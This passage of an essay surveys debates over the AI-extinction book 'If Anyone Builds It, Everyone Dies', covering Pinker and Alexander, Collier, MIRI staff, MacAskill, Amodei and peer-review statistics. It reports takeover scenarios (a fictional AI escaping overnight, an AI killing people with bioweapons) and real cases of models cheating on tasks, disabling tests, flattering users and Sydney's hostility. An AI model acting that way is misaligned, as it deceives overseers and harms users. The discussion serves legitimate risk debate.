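- politicians concentrate on laws about future AI.

The second premise is that, if the talk has these effects, it distracts people from the harm AI does today. The conclusion follows from the two premises, but Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the talk raised investment. They also point out that extra money could pay for work on present problems as well as future ones. They accept that executives are prominent in the debate, but many academics, politicians and philanthropists without the executives' interests also signed the best-known statement on extinction risk, from the Center for AI Safety.

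An experiment that tested the distraction charge directly also found that extinction stories did not lower readers' concern about present harms. But an experiment on readers can't measure the effect on legislatures, which have less time for deepfakes if they spend a session on superintelligence.

The distraction charge is also circular. *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?*, a 2018 blog post, responds to the psychologist Steven Pinker's objection that AI worries use up resources. It concedes that the concern is fair but says that it "begs the question", since people should spend resources on AI if and only if the risk is serious. A one-in-a-billion chance of extinction deserves very little attention, but if the chance is one in ten, deepfakes are the smaller problem. Critics who call extinction a distraction therefore need a separate argument that it is unlikely. Ball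 complains that the Anthropic engineer Evan Hubinger seems to have had no basis for putting the risk at more than 10% within a decade. That is a reason to ignore Hubinger's estimate, but it doesn't support a lower one.

The distraction charge is stronger against Yudkowsky's policy than against worry about AI in general. Some precautions reduce both present harm and the risk of extinction. Better security at OpenAI, for example, might have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, and it would also make it harder for a more dangerous system to escape. But a halt to work on superintelligence would leave today's models in use, and people would still use them for fraud and deepfakes. Someone who expects everyone to die can reasonably accept that, but someone who thinks extinction unlikely sees a great deal of political effort going into a measure that does nothing for people AI is hurting now.

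### The quarrel between Pinker and Alexander

In autumn 2026, complaints about motive and framing led to a public quarrel between Alexander and Pinker, who teaches at Harvard. Pinker had expressed scepticism about AI catastrophe in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, where he also warned that a constant "drumbeat of doom" affects people psychologically. He cited a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries, in which most respondents who thought their way of life would probably end within a century agreed that with the future so grim, people have to focus on themselves and those they love. The survey can't show whether pessimism caused this attitude.

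By 2023 his criticism had become harsher. In Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he called the debate "unmoored" from evolutionary biology, cognitive psychology and real AI, and accused its participants of "throwing in one dubious assumption after another". Small doubts about each step of a long argument do add up quickly. If each of the six steps in Yudkowsky's argument had an 80% chance of being true, given the steps before it, the chance that all six were true would be about 26%. To reach MIRI's 90%, the steps would have to average more than 98% each, which leaves little room for doubt about any of them, though MIRI may think they are that certain.

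On 20 September 2026, after some of Pinker's social media posts, Alexander told Pinker he had done "enough calling us paranoid and preposterous" and challenged him to a public debate. He also accused Pinker of saying, or helping others say, that people fear AI only because they are male, that their "unconventional lifestyles" make them untrustworthy, and that their beliefs are insensitive to people worried about nearer risks.

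In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined the debate six days later. He called such debates a spectator sport that rewards zingers, and thought any bets should be on verifiable predictions. He apologised for any inadvertent offence and said he had never called Alexander names. But he stood by his view that most "doomer" scenarios are preposterous, beginning with the AI that uses human bodies as raw material for paperclips. ("Doomer" is a usually hostile word for someone who thinks AI is likely to cause human extinction.) He wrote that people should not confuse an attack on an idea with an attack on a person. By that standard, the remarks Alexander complained about were unacceptable, whoever made them, because a person's sex or household has no bearing on what a superintelligence would do.

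Pinker also made four arguments in his letter. The first was that doom scenarios treat intelligence as a single quantity that rises from animals through dull and clever humans to an omniscient machine. In his view, any intelligent system is a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, called Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable" and then answered the argument. He said he needs no special theory of intelligence. GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, later models will be more intelligent still, and at some point they will pass humans. He expects progress to level off eventually but knows of no compelling argument that it will do so just short of the human level. He also said that mental abilities tend to go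 together. IQ tests rely on this in people, researchers have found similar patterns in rats and nonhuman primates, and the AI models that translate best are also the best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events.

This is a good reply to the first half of Pinker's objection but barely addresses the second. An AI could surpass people at nearly every mental task and still have to wait for the results of experiments. The length of that wait matters a great deal to the fifth step of Yudkowsky's argument, in which a superintelligence defeats humanity. But MIRI allows for the delay and does not assume omniscience, so Pinker is attacking a cruder claim than MIRI's. Alexander's point about successive GPT models supports only the first step, because a machine can be cleverer than people without having aims that would harm them.

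Pinker answered at much greater length on 23 November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026), which opens with one of the endings of "AI 2027", a scenario that Alexander and others published in April 2025. In that ending, an AI that seemed safe and had cured most diseases decides that people are in its way, infects almost everyone with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors. Pinker insists that Alexander means this as more than a thought experiment, since Alexander has put the chance of extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three.

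Pinker calls such estimates "moods with decimal points", according to *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satire that gives Pinker the match by two and a half points to one. Robbins also reports that Pinker is reassured by AI's dependence on chips and electricity that people supply, while Alexander expects people to hand over control of them. This dispute is more useful than the one about the meaning of intelligence, because observers can watch how much control people give up.

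By Robbins's account, Pinker and Alexander agree on a good deal. Both consider AI dangerous and want governments to regulate it rather than ban it, although Alexander thinks the world will need a permanent ban on smarter-than-human minds if alignment research falls short. Pinker's proposed safeguards include making companies pay for the harm they cause, and Alexander wants limits on computing power. Yudkowsky goes much further than either and wants governments to stop all work on superintelligence now.

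## The objection from people who share the worry

Some of the harshest reviews of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came from people who think AI might well kill everyone. When Scott Alexander was giving out AI safety grants, he asked MIRI why he should fund it over better-staffed rivals, and MIRI answered "moral clarity". In his review of the book, Alexander wrote that most people in the field, himself included, are "uncertain and confused". Several reviewers of that kind want the public to worry about AI but object to how Yudkowsky and Soares make the case. They complain that the pair are far surer than their argument justifies, tell parables when they could describe real systems, and demand a ban so sweeping that smaller measures look pointless.

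### How sure the argument lets anyone be

The book's thesis is that if anyone builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques", then "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". Clara Collier argues in *More Was Possible* (Collier, 2025), her review for the magazine Asterisk, that the word "will" depends on fast takeoff, a premise the authors barely mention. Fast takeoff is a sharp jump from AI that is worse than people at most intellectual tasks to AI that is better at nearly all of them. In Yudkowsky's older writing, the jump comes from an "intelligence explosion", his name for runaway self-improvement. Collier found two sentences on this in the introduction and no defence of it.

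She thinks Yudkowsky and Soares need the premise because they also write that "Humanity only gets one shot at the real test." If AI improves gradually, engineers can study each system, see where their methods fail and fix them before a slightly stronger system arrives. Their early failures are useless only if superintelligence is quite unlike anything they have worked on. Yudkowsky saw an earlier version of the review and replied that his arguments do not depend on fast takeoff.

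Max Harms of MIRI defends that reply in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (Harms, 2025). He says Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately wrote their fictional AI, Sable, so that it cannot improve itself much until it has taken over. He compares the problem to deflecting an asteroid spotted late. Engineers have learned a lot from past space missions about how to do it, but if they miss, they cannot try again. His colleague Rob Bensinger, in *A Reply to MacAskill on "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), imagines a general who receives one new soldier a day. The army grows smoothly, but there is still a first day on which a coup would succeed, and the general's good behaviour before that day is weak evidence of what happens after it.

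Both comparisons show that gradual progress doesn't guarantee safety. But to justify "will die", Harms and Bensinger would have to show that gradual progress hardly helps. Someone who had studied a hundred generals, including several who tried a coup too early and failed, would know a good deal about the next one. Harms accepts that researchers will probably learn something useful from weaker systems.

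Collier answered Harms in the comments under his essay. She withdrew her claim that the book needs an intelligence explosion, saying she had picked "the most extreme formulation", but she still thinks it needs some radical break. In the story, Sable's makers leave it to think for sixteen hours overnight, and by morning it has worked out how to change itself and escape. Bensinger says the book bases this leap on the performance of o3, an OpenAI model, and other commenters pointed to milder versions of the same behaviour in existing models. Collier replied that if Sable is only a stronger version of those models, lessons from controlling them should help to control Sable. She also doubts that any particular level of intelligence is enough to take over the world, because success depends on who is resisting and on biological experiments that an AI can't speed up just by thinking harder.

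Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher who used to work with Yudkowsky and Soares, identifies the gap in their argument more exactly in *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (2025). He is sympathetic to the claim that a superintelligence built with today's techniques, in a world like today's, would kill everyone. But Yudkowsky and Soares often leave out those conditions. To justify their book's unqualified title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they also need to claim that nothing likely to change before superintelligence arrives will make enough difference. By then, researchers may have spent years working with AIs much stronger than today's and seen them do real damage. Shlegeris says they give almost no argument that this experience won't save anyone.

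Bensinger does give one. He expects humans working with weaker AIs to make "basically none" of the progress needed, because an AI too simple to notice that its aims differ from ours is probably also too simple to solve alignment. This could be right, but it is a guess about which of two abilities will appear first. The philosopher William MacAskill, a co-founder of effective altruism, had criticised the book on X. In his reply to Bensinger, he asks how anyone can be so confident that all such work will not be enough, even with help from advanced AI and extra time.

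The complaint about overconfidence holds, at least against the book, and MIRI's staff have partly conceded it. A commenter who appears to be Harms agrees that the book "fails to provide an argument that it's certain that we'll die", and adds that he would be skeptical of a reader who came away as confident as Yudkowsky. He also says that he and some others at MIRI are more optimistic than Yudkowsky.

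Commentators disagree about how far a reader's estimate of the risk should fall. MacAskill has put the existential risk from AI at 1 to 10%. A reviewer called Nostream settled on 10 to 20%, reasoning that a reader who rejects any one of the book's claims should have an estimate about that low. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects to this reasoning in *More Reactions to "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), because disaster could still happen in other ways if one chain of events is broken. The same caution applies to multiplying the probabilities of Yudkowsky's six steps. The product is the chance that one particular argument is sound, and people could still die in a way the argument leaves out.

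### Parables and present-day systems

Yudkowsky and Soares begin chapters of their book with parables. Transformer's reviewer finds these often effective but needlessly self-referential, and quotes one that starts "Imagine, if you would — though of course nothing like this ever happened". The book also spends five pages on nuclear reactors and Chernobyl, but the reviewer thinks it makes far too little use of the growing evidence that real AI systems already behave in some of the ways Yudkowsky and Soares fear. A commenter under Harms's essay gives an example of such behavior, pointing out that o3 and two of Anthropic's models cheated on tasks, and that the companies knew this before release but could not fix it in time.

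Collier's version of the complaint is that Yudkowsky and Soares use evidence when it suits them and otherwise argue from first principles. In chapter five, they claim that an AI with strange aims would have no reason to keep people flourishing. They add that this is more or less the whole argument, and that they "could end the chapter here". They then answer some objections, such as that an AI might trade with people or keep them as pets, but Collier notes that people were already making all of these objections in 2008.

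Chapter two of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* relies heavily on how companies make AI now. It argues that because developers grow modern systems through training and don't write them line by line, nobody can put the right values in. Collier replies that Yudkowsky had reached the same conclusion by 2006, when he expected programmers to write AIs by hand. Harms says the older argument was that nobody knew how to write down the right values, or a procedure that would find them. If so, Collier is wrong to see a contradiction between the two arguments. But the conclusion has stayed the same while the technology has changed completely, so it is fair to ask what observation could count against it.

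Collier also disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. In 2023 it tried to break up the marriage of the columnist Kevin Roose and became furious when it failed. Yudkowsky and Soares use it as an example of an AI growing into an alien shape. Collier thinks it acted like a jealous ex-girlfriend, which is not alien at all. She adds that developers have largely fixed the problem, since ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users when she wrote and was very rarely hostile to them.

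Harms replies that nobody knows what Sydney's motives were, or whether it had any. He also says that a lack of open hostility is a poor measure of success, because other chatbots have encouraged users' delusions and coding models have quietly disabled tests. Another MIRI employee questions Collier's claim that chatbots flatter people because flattery keeps them engaged. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues tested the related idea that models learn to flatter from human ratings. When they used a model of those ratings to select answers, only one of three kinds of flattery increased. Two of the three increased during training, but the model already flattered people before that training.

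Collier was therefore too quick to say that she understood why these systems misbehave. But Harms's reply also weakens the book's argument. If nobody knows what caused Sydney's outburst, it is no better evidence of alien drives than of human ones.

Yudkowsky's comparison of AI training with evolution has a similar weakness. MacAskill objects that evolution had no goal of producing creatures whose aims would hold up in new surroundings, whereas engineers can train and test AI for that. Harms, in *Max Harms's Shortform*, agrees that the comparison is "of limited value" and thinks he and MacAskill differ mainly over how competent the engineers will be.

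Bensinger says the comparison with evolution only illustrates the argument, and he restates it without evolution. In his version, training for success produces a tangle of drives that happen to balance out when the system succeeds. Today's models show signs of such tangles, and companies treat the symptoms one at a time, so a safeguard may fail as soon as a user switches to Portuguese. This version is more persuasive than a parable because anyone with access to a model can check it. It establishes that fixes have been shallow so far, but MacAskill and Shlegeris are betting that researchers will find deeper ones.

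Critics have sometimes gone too far. Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that a machine could run human-quality thought 10,000 times faster than a brain. They note that transistors switch at least a billion times a second, while a fast neuron fires about a hundred times. Even if it takes a thousand switches to do the work of one firing, the transistor would do that work 10,000 times faster. One critic called this an "egregious error" because switching speed is not the same as speed of thought. Another critic later withdrew an objection to the passage and called the argument "directionally correct".

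Transformer's reviewer also asks why a superintelligence would exterminate people when people have let monkeys live. A reader replied in the comments that human activity endangers more than half of primate species, because people have generally cared more about timber and farmland. That is a good answer to anyone who expects a superintelligence to be kind, but most of those species still exist, so the comparison doesn't support the claim in the book's title that everyone would die.

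Some reviewers think the parables suit the intended audience. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review*, by a lay reader in Spain, points out that each chapter has QR codes linking to technical material and objections. Shlegeris disagrees with the thesis but knows of nothing half as good at explaining the basic danger to laypeople. The complaint about evidence is therefore fair when applied to the printed book, but less fair when applied to MIRI's case as a whole. Still, because the book is meant to win readers' support for a worldwide ban, it should probably contain the best evidence for one.

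### The ban and the smaller measures

Yudkowsky and Soares write that "all over the Earth, it must become illegal for AI companies to charge ahead". They suggest that an international authority should monitor anyone who owns more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024. They would also ban publishing research into more powerful AI techniques. Collier reports that mainstream safety organisations think these policies are impossible to carry out and that trying would ruin the world economy.

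Harms finds the economic claim strange. Chips of that kind cost around $30,000 each, so the limit would affect people with more than $200,000 of specialised hardware, and they would face inspections rather than confiscation. Existing chatbots could stay. Some commenters who shared his other views worried more about the cost. One estimated that more than a tenth of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, depends on AI, and expected a market crash and perhaps a small recession. Collier's prediction looks exaggerated, but a ban would still be expensive.

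MacAskill is more concerned that demanding a global ban distracts people from measures that governments and researchers could take now. He thinks a ban is very unlikely, and that a badly implemented one could give lagging developers time to catch up with the leaders. He prefers what he calls an "everything and the kitchen sink" approach, which combines many technical and political measures that each reduce the risk a little. He also fears that people will give up if they hear that only an impossible treaty can save them.

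MacAskill's example is a conversation with someone rich enough to double philanthropic spending on AI safety. This person took the risk of an AI takeover very seriously but thought "AI safety" meant stopping AI, considered that a dumb idea and was annoyed to keep hearing it. MacAskill guesses that Yudkowsky's TIME article was a big factor. However, the example concerns only one donor, and the link to the article is a guess. MacAskill is also unsure whether the campaign does more harm than good.

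Bensinger at first thought MacAskill was asking governments to let companies race. MacAskill denied this, admitted that he had worded his remarks on regulation poorly, and said that having the option to slow AI development would be extremely valuable. Yudkowsky and Soares want that option too. They would accept preparations for a later pause as a worthwhile first step, but would not consider them enough. The two camps are therefore closer on policy for the next few years than their reviews suggest.

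The authors also have an argument for stopping that doesn't require certainty. They imagine AI companies climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings five times as much money as the last, but the top one explodes and kills everyone, and nobody knows which rung that is. "If we can't stop climbing while uncertainty remains, we predictably die," they write. If each rung has a 5% chance of being the fatal one, a company that climbs ten rungs has about a 40% chance of killing everyone. Bensinger similarly argues that no sane parent would let their family board a plane with a one in ten chance of crashing.

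MacAskill and Shlegeris could dispute the arithmetic in the ladder analogy, because they think climbers learn as they go and can make later rungs safer. Even so, the analogy shows that Yudkowsky and Soares could have argued for strict controls without claiming near-certainty. Shlegeris says he would have been "entirely on board" with a book arguing that survival is unclear and that developers should have to show an extremely low probability of extinction. He told Bensinger that such weaker claims matter most for decisions, and that Yudkowsky and Soares had chosen to emphasise a stronger one they could not justify.

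MIRI's defenders say they consider present safety work insufficient, not useless. Harms does such work himself, and the authors call researchers who study the insides of AI models "heroes". But Bensinger also writes that gradual progress improves the odds only as much as driving off a 200-foot cliff instead of a 2,000-foot one. Someone who believes that will see little reason to fund research that makes gradual progress. So MacAskill's complaint describes the message fairly, even though MIRI's policies leave room for smaller steps.

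### Amodei on "doomerism"

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a related criticism in January 2026. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), a long essay on the dangers of AI, he urges readers to avoid "doomerism", by which he means the belief that doom is inevitable and, more generally, "thinking about AI risks in a quasi-religious way". He writes that in 2023 and 2024 "some of the least sensible voices rose to the top", using "off-putting language reminiscent of religion or science fiction" and calling for extreme actions without the evidence to justify them. He says this made a backlash inevitable. He names nobody in this passage, but Yudkowsky's TIME article of March 2023, which proposed airstrikes on rogue data centres if necessary, fits the description.

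The Spanish reviewer had a similar reaction to the book. He got "a theological rather than scientific vibe" from a danger that nobody can test, reverse or see inside, and that arrives without warning. He added that this didn't make the idea false, and he still put the risk at about one in five.

Unlike most people who compare AI doom to religion, Amodei explains what he thinks is wrong with the argument. Pessimists reason that an AI trained on many tasks will learn that power helps with all of them, and so will seek power over people. Amodei thinks they mistake "a vague conceptual argument" for "definitive proof". In his view, they assume that an AI pursues a single narrow goal. Anthropic's researchers have instead found that models absorb many humanlike personas from the text they learn from, and that later training makes some of these more prominent.

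He does not find this very reassuring, because a model might learn from science fiction to rebel, or decide that it is in a video game that it wins by killing all the other players. He considers misalignment a real risk that will be hard to deal with, but denies that anyone can show from first principles that it is inevitable or even probable. His complaint is much the same as Collier's and Shlegeris's, and he has more than a decade of experience building AI systems.

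He also runs one of the companies that Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop, and few people would lose more if the public agreed with them. His financial interest matters more to his judgement that stopping or even substantially slowing AI is "fundamentally untenable" than to his account of how models behave, which outside researchers can examine. He argues that if companies in democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. That may be true, but he calls belief in inevitable doom "self-fulfilling", and his own belief could be too, because governments are less likely to attempt a treaty if the heads of leading AI companies tell them it can't work.

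The charge of fatalism only partly fits Yudkowsky. His "death with dignity" post came close to fatalism, but he and Soares say in their book that people will die if someone builds superintelligence, and they campaign to stop anyone from building it. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz accuses Amodei of trying to look like the sensible middle ground while "striking down anyone who speaks too plainly".

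## The defence of plain speech and open publication

MIRI chose its blunt style on purpose. Gretta Duleba, its communications manager, wrote in MIRI's 2024 communications strategy that several people had advised her to be more diplomatic, stay close to mainstream opinion and save up credibility. She rejected the advice, saying that MIRI was "simply telling the truth as we know it". Nate Soares has gone further, accusing many people who worry about AI of being "far too cowardly" in what they say. The main arguments defending where Yudkowsky publishes are older and come from a 2012 dispute on LessWrong.

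### Saying what one believes

Defenders of plain speech argue that people who soften the message to seem respectable are misleading their audience. If a researcher thinks AI will probably kill everyone but tells a legislator only that it raises serious challenges, the statement is true, but the legislator will come away with a false idea of what the researcher believes. Yudkowsky acted on this view in 2023, when he declined to sign the pause letter because he thought it asked for too little.

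Duleba adds practical reasons for speaking plainly. Plenty of organisations already make the moderate case, and she says many of their staff privately agree with MIRI, so somebody ought to state that view openly. She also thinks audiences are numb to ordinary politics and can tell when someone is manipulating them. Her main reason is that MIRI wants the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Legislators normally trade concessions, and she expects them to bargain any bill meant to prevent extinction down to something useless unless they understand why it matters. She thinks only "the full unvarnished message" can persuade them to do something so drastic.

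A clear demand also gives an official something definite to accept or refuse. MIRI pairs its large demand with a smaller one, that governments and companies build an "off-switch". Duleba uses the term for the international agreements, controls on computing power and procedures they would need to halt dangerous work if they later decided to. An official who doubts the extinction argument could still support the smaller demand.

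In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, an essay from mid-2025, Soares illustrates the harm of hedging with SB 1047, a California bill that more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to write openly about extinction and to include strong enforcement. The legislature weakened the bill before passing it, and the governor then vetoed it. A friend of Soares who had helped draft it concluded that it had been slightly too controversial, but Soares thought it had been too timid. National politicians were describing AI regulation as a gift to China or to big technology companies, and he believed a request for annual reports gave them no reason to think otherwise, since people who expect everyone to die would usually ask for much more.

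His point makes sense as a matter of evidence. A frightened scientist might ask for annual reports, but so might a large company that wants to burden its smaller rivals. A politician therefore learns little from that request about who is asking or why. Hardly any lobbyist would ask for a worldwide halt, so that demand is a more reliable sign of sincere fear, though it doesn't show that the fear is justified.

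Soares concedes that the story of SB 1047 fits his friend's theory as well as his own. He puts more weight on the advance praise for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals: five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one said they had no time. He acknowledges that this evidence is selective, since few of the celebrities they emailed without an introduction replied, most people who work in AI declined to comment, and members of Congress who praised the book in private would not do so publicly. The friend found the endorsements surprising but still wasn't sure that a bolder bill would have done better in 2023. Endorsing a book is also a much smaller commitment than voting for a treaty, and Soares gives no example of a blunt message that led to a law.

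### Alexander on "moral clarity"

Scott Alexander's review of the book explains the "moral clarity" that MIRI offered him. Alexander says most people in AI safety want to keep companies honest, help the responsible ones stay competitive and study how AI systems form goals, and to decide what to do once the danger is easier to understand. MIRI considers this about as useful as wearing a hard hat against an asteroid. Its unqualified warnings are valuable, and missing from the others' work, if it is right about the size of the danger, but they only make its mistake more persuasive if it is wrong.

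Alexander thinks both camps are sincere, but he observes that each also believes its own style is better public relations. The moderates think caution keeps them on good terms with universities, companies and governments. MIRI thinks the public is sick of carefully tested phrases and might rise up against AI if someone put the case plainly. Both groups have a motive to believe this, since it spares them from having to choose between honesty and effectiveness. Neither group's confidence in its tactics is therefore worth much without evidence from actual audiences.

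Alexander's best reason for trusting Yudkowsky's instincts is *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long work of fan fiction that Yudkowsky wrote when almost nobody else was working full-time on AI risk. Alexander and others gently suggested that this was a poor use of his time. Hundreds of thousands of people read it, and Alexander still meets students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who admit in private that it led them to work on AI safety. So respectable advisers were wrong about Yudkowsky at least once. But Yudkowsky was entertaining clever students over many chapters, not asking a legislature for anything, so the story's success is weak evidence that blunt demands work in politics.

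Alexander calls the book impressive and would recommend it to ordinary readers, but two of his complaints are about choices that Yudkowsky and Soares could have avoided without being dishonest. He thinks the story of Sable's takeover sounds like "unnecessarily dramatic sci-fi". It depends on an invented technique that makes Sable much cleverer when it runs on more chips at once. The technique moves the story away from the future that moderates expect, in which many competing AIs improve gradually, and towards the one MIRI expects, in which one AI suddenly becomes dangerous. He says Yudkowsky and Soares should argue that such a technique is likely if they believe it is, and that otherwise they have no good reason to include it.

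Alexander also wishes they had written less about enforcing a ban and more about how they expect to get major countries to agree to one. Their plan includes military strikes on a rogue state's data centres, even if that state threatens nuclear war. Alexander regards this as standard arms control and would have covered it in a sentence. They made it prominent instead, and critics who want to make Yudkowsky look like a warmonger love to quote it. A shorter treatment could have been just as honest.

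Alexander raises a deeper difficulty for plain speech when he asks why most people ignore such warnings. They have heard that falling sperm counts, dying insects or collapsing birth rates will ruin everything, and they can't investigate every claim, so they wait for firmer evidence. Waiting is often wise, as when fear of overpopulation led governments to sterilise millions of people by force and the disaster never came. But in early 2020 the same habit left countries unprepared for COVID. He suggests that anyone making a convincing case about AI would explain why people should make an exception for it. Bluntness alone can't do that, because the people who predicted disasters that never happened were often blunt too.

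The argument from candour is sound but limited. A person who puts the risk at 95% should not pretend to put it at 5%. But stating a belief honestly is not evidence that it is correct, and honesty also requires a speaker to mention doubts and conditions. A fully candid account of MIRI's views would mention that some of its own staff are more optimistic than Yudkowsky. Candour also does not excuse arrogance. Soares says he uses "cowardice" to describe what people say, not their tone, and he accepts that seeming arrogant or overconfident can annoy people and cause a backlash.

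### The 2012 dispute about academic papers

Duleba wants MIRI to keep talking to highly technical audiences as well as politicians, because she thinks only the technical audiences can hold it to a high standard. She calls this "putting ourselves on trial". Most academics would expect such scrutiny to involve journals. Yudkowsky's circle already disagreed about journal publication in 2012, when MIRI was still the Singularity Institute and had begun to publish more papers.

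That year Alyssa Vance, a LessWrong contributor, argued on the forum that academic papers were a terrible way to discuss how to build safe AI. Her first complaint was that a paper takes months to write and months more to publish, while a blogger can get comments within hours and answer them the next day. The delay matters most when each idea depends on earlier ones, as in Yudkowsky's Sequences. She pointed out that when Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long critique of the institute on LessWrong, Yudkowsky wrote a long reply in about three weeks.

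Vance also thought papers reached too few people. Journals often charged $30 or more for an article, few people read outside their own field, and the average LessWrong post got more views than most academic books got sales. The institute's papers were mostly philosophical, and she couldn't remember a paper's informal philosophical argument changing her mind. She added that universities reward conformity, that referees reject good work and miss obvious errors, and that nearly all the community's ideas had come from conversations and mailing lists.

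Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute at the time, replied that she had misunderstood what the papers were for. Almost all the research took place in conversation, by email and on forums, and nobody waited for a journal before moving on. The institute put most of its papers online when they were written and made all of them free to read. He published papers because busy scientists receive many theories from strangers and use peer review to decide what to read. Several people who later became important in the field had come to it through Yudkowsky's two chapters of 2008 or a paper by Nick Bostrom.

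Muehlhauser also thought that writing papers improved the work itself, because it forced him to write clearly, organise his argument and connect it to existing research. He contrasted this with Yudkowsky's long online debate with Robin Hanson, in which readers could interpret every other paragraph in several ways and had no references to check. He also pointed to a proposal by Yudkowsky for what a superintelligence should aim at, which cited nobody even though philosophers had discussed the same questions for centuries. He said Yudkowsky found academic writing very difficult. Muehlhauser found only some of the referees' comments on two of his own chapters useful, but using those made the chapters much better.

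Muehlhauser has the stronger argument. Delay is a reason to post an argument before submitting it, but not to leave it unsubmitted for years. *AGI Ruin* has been online since June 2022, and even a slow journal would have reached a decision by now. Posting the same text on a free website would also answer the complaint about readership. But Vance was right that academic formats can be too narrow. Muehlhauser himself thought a computing magazine might reject an article he wrote with Bostrom because it was too philosophical and too short to answer every common objection. An argument that draws on machine learning, evolution and biotechnology has the same problem on a larger scale, and Yudkowsky might need to divide it among several papers.

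People repeated the quarrel in *Publish or perish*, a later LessWrong discussion. One participant said that a lot of important technical work is hard to explain to anyone outside its subfield, and doubted that machine learning conferences were the answer. Another replied that people were writing sub-par forum posts when they could have been aiming for greater clarity.

### Research that MIRI kept private

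Publishing on a forum at least lets outsiders read the work. In November 2018, Soares announced in MIRI's *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* that most of the institute's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep results internal unless someone decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety.

MIRI was in a hurry and thought its unfinished ideas would be of little use to others. Soares compared them to the physicist Michael Faraday's hundreds of pages of laboratory notes on his intuitions about electromagnetism. James Clerk Maxwell later condensed those intuitions into a few equations, and most scientists could safely wait for the equations.

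A second worry was that research into controlling AI might also help people build it. Soares gave two mathematical examples. Interval arithmetic tracks rounding errors in a calculation but doesn't make computers faster, so a discovery like that would be safe to share. Probability theory looked just as abstract, but people later used it to invent machine learning. MIRI could not tell in advance which kind of discovery it would make. Its researchers had also begun to avoid ideas that might be unsafe to publish, and they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats. Even when a fear turned out to be "paranoid or silly upon reflection", they found it useful to have the idea first and worry about publication afterwards.

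MIRI itself said it expected publishing less of its research to have substantial drawbacks. It would get less scientific feedback from visitors and from researchers elsewhere, and donors would find it harder to judge whether its work deserved support. Axios reported that Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, thought the policy useful, if only because it would show others what happens when an AI research organisation publishes less. OpenAI had already written in its own charter that it expected safety and security concerns to "reduce our traditional publishing in the future".

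Concern about dangerous knowledge is reasonable, but secrecy prevents every kind of outside check, including the informal comments that Yudkowsky's defenders prefer to refereeing. Muehlhauser had seen the problem in 2012, when he said that the institute could not convince people it could do research by telling them about work it could never reveal. When Soares announced in 2020 that this research push had mostly failed, outsiders had to take his word for it and could not tell whether the problem was too hard, the approach was wrong or the team gave up too early. The difference matters because a well-documented failure by capable people would be some evidence for Yudkowsky's claim that alignment is extremely difficult. The policy didn't stop anyone from examining the six steps of the extinction argument, though, because that argument is public.

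### Preprints and noisy referees

Yudkowsky's defenders can also point out that AI researchers rely heavily on unreviewed work. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of research cited in public comments on AI rules, found that 41.9% of citations to research articles were to preprints. *State of the Art of LLM-Enabled Interaction with Visualization* (2026), a survey of work on language models and charts, included preprints partly because many landmark AI papers may never go through peer review.

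The comparison makes forum posts look better than they should, though. Of the 921 different preprints in the study of public comments, 43.5% later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue, and more may follow. The survey found 78 preprints and included 3 after its own screening. Computer scientists also treat new experiments and opinion pieces differently. 404 Media reported that arXiv, the main preprint server for computer science, had been flooded with papers that AI made quick and easy to write. arXiv now requires proof of successful peer review before it will consider a survey or a position paper, the academic equivalent of an opinion piece, in that field. *AGI Ruin* would probably count as a position paper, so even arXiv might reject it.

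A better argument is that referees often disagree. NeurIPS, one of the leading machine learning conferences, has tested this twice by sending about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment in 2014 and analysed it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues reported the second in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023).

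| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | about 50% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

About half the accepted papers would therefore have been rejected if different people had judged them. The committees agreed even less on the top papers. In 2021 one picked 29 for special prominence and the other picked 25, with only 3 in common. After correcting for harsh and generous referees, Cortes and Lawrence estimated that half of the variation in scores came from opinions that other referees did not share.

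More recent work suggests that the problem persists. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, used public scores to estimate that two committees at ICLR, another leading conference, would have disagreed on 20 to 25% of papers between 2017 and 2025, with no clear upward trend. Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*, found more cause for concern in the scores referees gave before authors replied and referees conferred. In their simulation of ICLR 2027, which received more than 40,000 submissions, fresh referees would choose only 47% of the papers that the first referees chose, down from 56% for ICLR 2023. Choosing at random would give 32%. They attribute most of the latest drop to a coarser rating scale and fewer reviews per paper. The two findings are compatible, since Huang used scores from after the discussion, and Arbuzov and colleagues found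 no clear trend in those either.

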